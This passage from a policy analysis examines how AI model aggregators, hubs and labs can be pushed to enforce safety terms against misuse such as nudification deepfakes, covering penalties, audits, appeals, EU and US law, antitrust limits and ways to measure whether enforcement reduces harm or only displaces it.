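A conditional safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken certain precautions. Suppose misuse through the imaginary aggregator would cause $1.5 million of expected harm a month, the identity check would prevent $1 million of it, and the aggregator is liable for 10% of any harm that occurs. Running the check cuts the aggregator's expected liability from $150,000 a month to $50,000. If the check also qualified it for a safe harbour, the remaining $50,000 would disappear, and the monthly saving from running the check would rise from $100,000 to $150,000. A safe harbour gives no incentive to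 a company that already faces no liability.

Similarly, British bribery law makes a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends "failure to prevent" liability on the British model for the suppliers behind sexual deepfakes, including app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Nudification sites depend on large suppliers. Mantzarlis found that they used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight models. Cloudflare could stop serving such a site, but Alibaba can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

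Certification and safe harbours can be combined, for example by giving legal protection to aggregators that pass an independent audit. The auditor then needs a reason to be strict. If aggregators choose and pay their own auditors, they may look for lenient ones, as drivers do with smog tests. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random.

### How large a penalty, and how small a leaving share

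In the earlier example with two aggregators, each had to face a penalty of more than $210,000 a month before it would run the identity check regardless of what its rival did. That figure assumed 80% of the affected spending would move to a lax rival. If less spending would move, a smaller penalty would be enough.

Each aggregator earns $200,000 a month in fees on the affected spending. If both run the check, each loses $50,000. An aggregator that stops running it avoids that loss and gains 200,000ρ in fees from its strict rival, but pays the penalty, P. Strictness is therefore the better choice when

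P > $50,000 + $200,000 × ρ

Against a lax rival, the first number falls to $30,000, so a penalty that meets the condition above is large enough in both cases.

The aggregators already expect to lose $100,000 a month through lawsuits and lost business if they skip the check. The table shows the extra penalty a lab would have to add. The last column assumes that the lab's audits catch a lax aggregator in one month out of four, so each fine has to be four times the extra penalty.

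| Leaving share (ρ) | Total penalty needed | Extra penalty needed | Fine if audits catch one month in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | $210,000 | $110,000 | $440,000 |
| **50%** | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| **25%** | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

These are break-even figures, so the penalty has to be slightly higher, or the leaving share slightly lower, for strictness to pay.

To reduce the leaving share, a lab should start with the route most customers would take. Suppose 80% of spending would leave, with 50 percentage points going to aggregators that resell the same lab's model without the check and 30 points going to open-weight models. If the lab requires the check wherever it sells the model, the leaving share could fall to 30%. But if 20 of those 50 points move to open-weight models instead, it falls only to 50%. The necessary fine is then $200,000, less than half of what it was.

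The lab could also audit more often. If it caught a lax aggregator every second month, a fine of $100,000 would be enough at a 50% leaving share. Doubling the chance of being caught raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine, but a small company may not be able to pay a very large fine. Curl and Rozenshtein note that research on crime also suggests the certainty of punishment deters people much more than its severity, and they conclude that governments may do better to invest in detection than to raise penalties.

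They also warn that if new companies can easily enter a market, rules that bind only existing companies may move the activity to less scrupulous providers. A new aggregator needs little more than software and accounts with inference providers, so a lab's audits should cover new resellers as well as the largest ones.

### Notice, appeals and tests

Strict enforcement can harm many honest customers, even with a filter that seems accurate. Suppose 100 of an aggregator's 100,000 developers are misusing its models. A filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest developers, or 999 accounts. If the aggregator automatically closed every flagged account, about 92% of the closed accounts would belong to honest developers.

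An aggregator can avoid most of this damage by telling developers which term they seem to have broken, what they can do about it and by when. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress, the aggregator can suspend the account and then review the decision within a day or two. According to Klyman, only two of the ten leading labs in a 2023 transparency index gave users any justification when enforcing their policies, and only three disclosed how they enforced them.

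Tests should copy what a dishonest customer would do. To check an identity requirement, a lab could hire testers to try to open accounts with missing or false documents. If the aggregator wrongly accepts one in 20 such applications, 60 attempts give the lab about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The aggregator should agree to the testing in its contract, but should not know which accounts belong to the testers.

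Testers may also need legal protection. Mantzarlis describes a test of ten nudification sites that used a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid undressing a real person without consent. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. But because the picture wasn't of a real person, the test couldn't show whether the sites would have stopped a user who lacked consent. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for tests with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose. The EU regulation accepts testing for child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence for such testing.

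The published results should include the tests an intermediary failed as well as the accounts it closed. They should also show how quickly it acted, how many decisions it reversed on appeal, and how its decisions varied with the size of the customer. Otherwise, an intermediary can look strict by closing thousands of tiny accounts.

### What the law requires of intermediaries

Most laws that apply to AI intermediaries were written for others, such as model developers or websites where people post pictures.

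| Law | Clearly covered | Disputed or probably outside |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models** | The lab or person that uploads a model | An aggregator that only resells access |
| **EU ban on nudification systems** | Those who develop and offer such systems, and those who use them to make banned images | Hubs that run users' tools; model files with no interface |
| **EU Digital Services Act** | Hubs, once they know about illegal content they store | Aggregators that only pass requests on |
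| **US and UK rules on intimate images** | Sites where users post such images | Models that could make the images |

The AI Act puts most duties on a model's "provider". Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a party that develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to another's repository is the provider. Offering a model through a hub, an API or a cloud service for the first time counts as placing it on the EU market, but that doesn't make the hub or cloud company its provider. If a lab has clearly excluded the EU, a developer who builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties.

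These guidelines leave out many of the files on a hub. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The small add-on files that let an image generator reproduce one person's face normally take far less computing to train.

The act also regulates suppliers to "high-risk" systems, such as some that screen job applicants. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An aggregator or cloud company could be one of these suppliers, but the 2026 regulation postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

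The EU's nudification ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026. It applies to systems built to make such images, and to other systems that can easily make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such images. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

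Someone who builds an undressing tool on Hugging Face is probably its provider. It is less clear whether Hugging Face, which runs the tool on its own machines, also has a provider's duty. The regulation suggests that providers who keep control of a system through a platform could track and report misuse, but it doesn't explain when a platform becomes the provider of somebody else's system. The Commission could still clarify this in its draft guidelines, which are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

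Open-weight models caused a separate dispute. In April, before lawmakers settled the final text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their systems. The final law partly accepts this: it requires reasonable safeguards but excludes misuse that needs significant technical changes. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is responsible for the modified system. This makes it easier to hold the uploader of a modified model responsible, though finding them may still be difficult.

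The Digital Services Act may give hubs a more immediate reason to act. Under this EU law, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload if it doesn't know the material is there, but it must act quickly once it does. It must also let people report material and explain its decisions to remove it, though it has no general duty to monitor what users upload. Now that offering a nudification system is illegal, a specific report about one on a hub probably counts as a report of illegal content. An aggregator that keeps no prompts is harder to classify, because most of the act's duties for hosts depend on storing what users provide.

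Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules under the act and must assess and reduce the wider risks they create. On the first day of the nudification ban, the Commission used these rules to ask Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these apps. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, though the legal threshold also counts visitors without accounts.

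US and UK rules require sites to remove AI-generated intimate images that have already been posted within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues point out. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* contrasts this focus on posted images with the EU's decision to target the systems that make them. A victim can use the 48-hour rule to get a fake image taken down, but probably not the model that produced it. California's law on third parties that help create such images may reach further.

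In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report large training projects by some of them. The proposal was not binding, and because it covered companies that rent out computing, it might not have applied to an aggregator that only forwards requests. It would also have done little about Americans who misuse models.

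### Agreeing on terms without breaking antitrust law

Two aggregators could escape their prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to run the same identity check, but antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, even for a good reason. US courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal regardless of their effects. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a shared safety standard, and are likely to be more suspicious if the companies use it to shut out a rival.

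In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. To win, they will have to show that there was an agreement, since competitors can reach the same opinion separately. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. A developer could make a similar complaint if several aggregators agreed on an expensive way to screen customers, although this case isn't about screening.

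Companies disagree about how big an obstacle this is. Before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026 by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could describe acceptable kinds of cooperation without giving the largest AI companies general permission to make agreements.

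Intermediaries can design a standard to reduce the legal risk. The safest common term is one the law already requires. A lab can also impose a term on its own resellers without consulting other labs, as OpenAI did with its approval rule. However, a powerful company can break antitrust law by itself if it uses such a rule to exclude competitors. If companies write a standard together, an independent body should run the process, publish its criteria and accept any company that meets them. The members shouldn't discuss prices or how much particular customers spend.

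A shared ban list needs similar limits. It could give a code for each banned account, the type of abuse, the date and a summary of the evidence, and let each aggregator decide whether to act. This is legally safer than agreeing that one company's ban binds all the others, and a wrongly banned developer might still find service elsewhere. Abusers might too, so companies will want to make bans automatic only in the most serious cases, and to get legal advice first.

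### Signs that enforcement is failing

Four patterns suggest that a safety term isn't doing its job, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules without removals** | Removals compared with violations that outside testers find | Violations are rare |
| **Removals without a fall in use** | Use across all the main routes | Use would otherwise have grown |
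| **Bans that hit only small customers** | Penalties for similar violations by customers of different sizes | Large customers fix problems faster |
| **Terms that mainly exclude rivals** | Decisions on rivals and other companies with similar safeguards | The rivals are less safe |

On the day the EU's nudification ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, as NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported. The Austrian politician Lena Schilling compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

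One day is too short a time to judge a law, but enforcement already had gaps. National authorities enforce the law alongside the Commission's AI Office, and Austria had not yet named its authority, according to a press release from Schilling's party, Grüne (2026). Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Germany was better prepared, with more than 40 new posts at the responsible agency.

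To detect the second sign, a regulator has to look beyond the number of takedowns. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 were shown in or associated with deepfake pornography, but they found manipulated images still online for only eight, all women. Many of the others appeared in search listings for pages that no longer worked or may never have had such an image. These listings can still hurt the people named, but a regulator should count them separately from live images to see whether removals are working.

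Favouritism towards large customers can be hard to detect because it may be written into private contracts. Klyman warns that a company in a prohibited industry, such as weapons, may negotiate its own terms with a lab while the public sees only the general ban. Labs could publish the number and type of exemptions without naming the customers, so that outsiders could tell whether a lab had exempted two hospitals or half its large accounts.

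The fourth sign requires comparing similar companies. For example, the Falcon licence's ban on offering the model through an API could prevent unsupervised use, but it could also protect the lab from competing hosts. The safety explanation would be more convincing if the lab allowed hosts that monitored for abuse. The ban would look mainly commercial if the lab refused every host but sold its own unmonitored API.

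### Telling reduction from displacement

To find out whether a term reduces harm, a regulator or lab needs measurements from before the term takes effect, from the places people might move to, and from a similar group it doesn't cover. The nudification ban already has a baseline. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

Suppose that a year later, monthly EU visits to the ten sites have fallen to 2.3 million. If visits from other countries have fallen by 10%, EU visits would probably have dropped to about 5.7 million without the ban, so the ban accounts for a fall of about 3.4 million. Suppose also that EU visits to similar sites and apps are 2.4 million higher than the trend elsewhere would predict. This would mean that about 70% of the lost visits moved to other services. The ban would still have reduced visits by about a million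 a month, or 18%, but a regulator who looked only at the original ten sites would think the reduction was more than three times as large.

Even this comparison misses some displacement. A person in Germany who uses a virtual private network can appear to be in the United States, which makes the ban look more effective than it is. Visit counts also leave out people who run a downloaded model at home. Regulators should measure the harm as well, for example by repeating the search for politicians' names and asking a random sample of students each year whether anyone has made a fake nude of them. Reports to helplines are also useful, but they may rise because more victims know where to get help.

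An aggregator with a shared ban list can measure more directly how many banned users move to other services. For each banned account, it can ask the other aggregators whether the same code has appeared on their services in the 90 days after the ban, and whether their filters have flagged it again. If 40 of 100 banned accounts reappear, at least 40% of the users have moved. The true share may be higher, because some will have registered with a new email address or switched to a downloaded model. The aggregators can estimate part of this gap by checking whether new accounts use the same payment cards.
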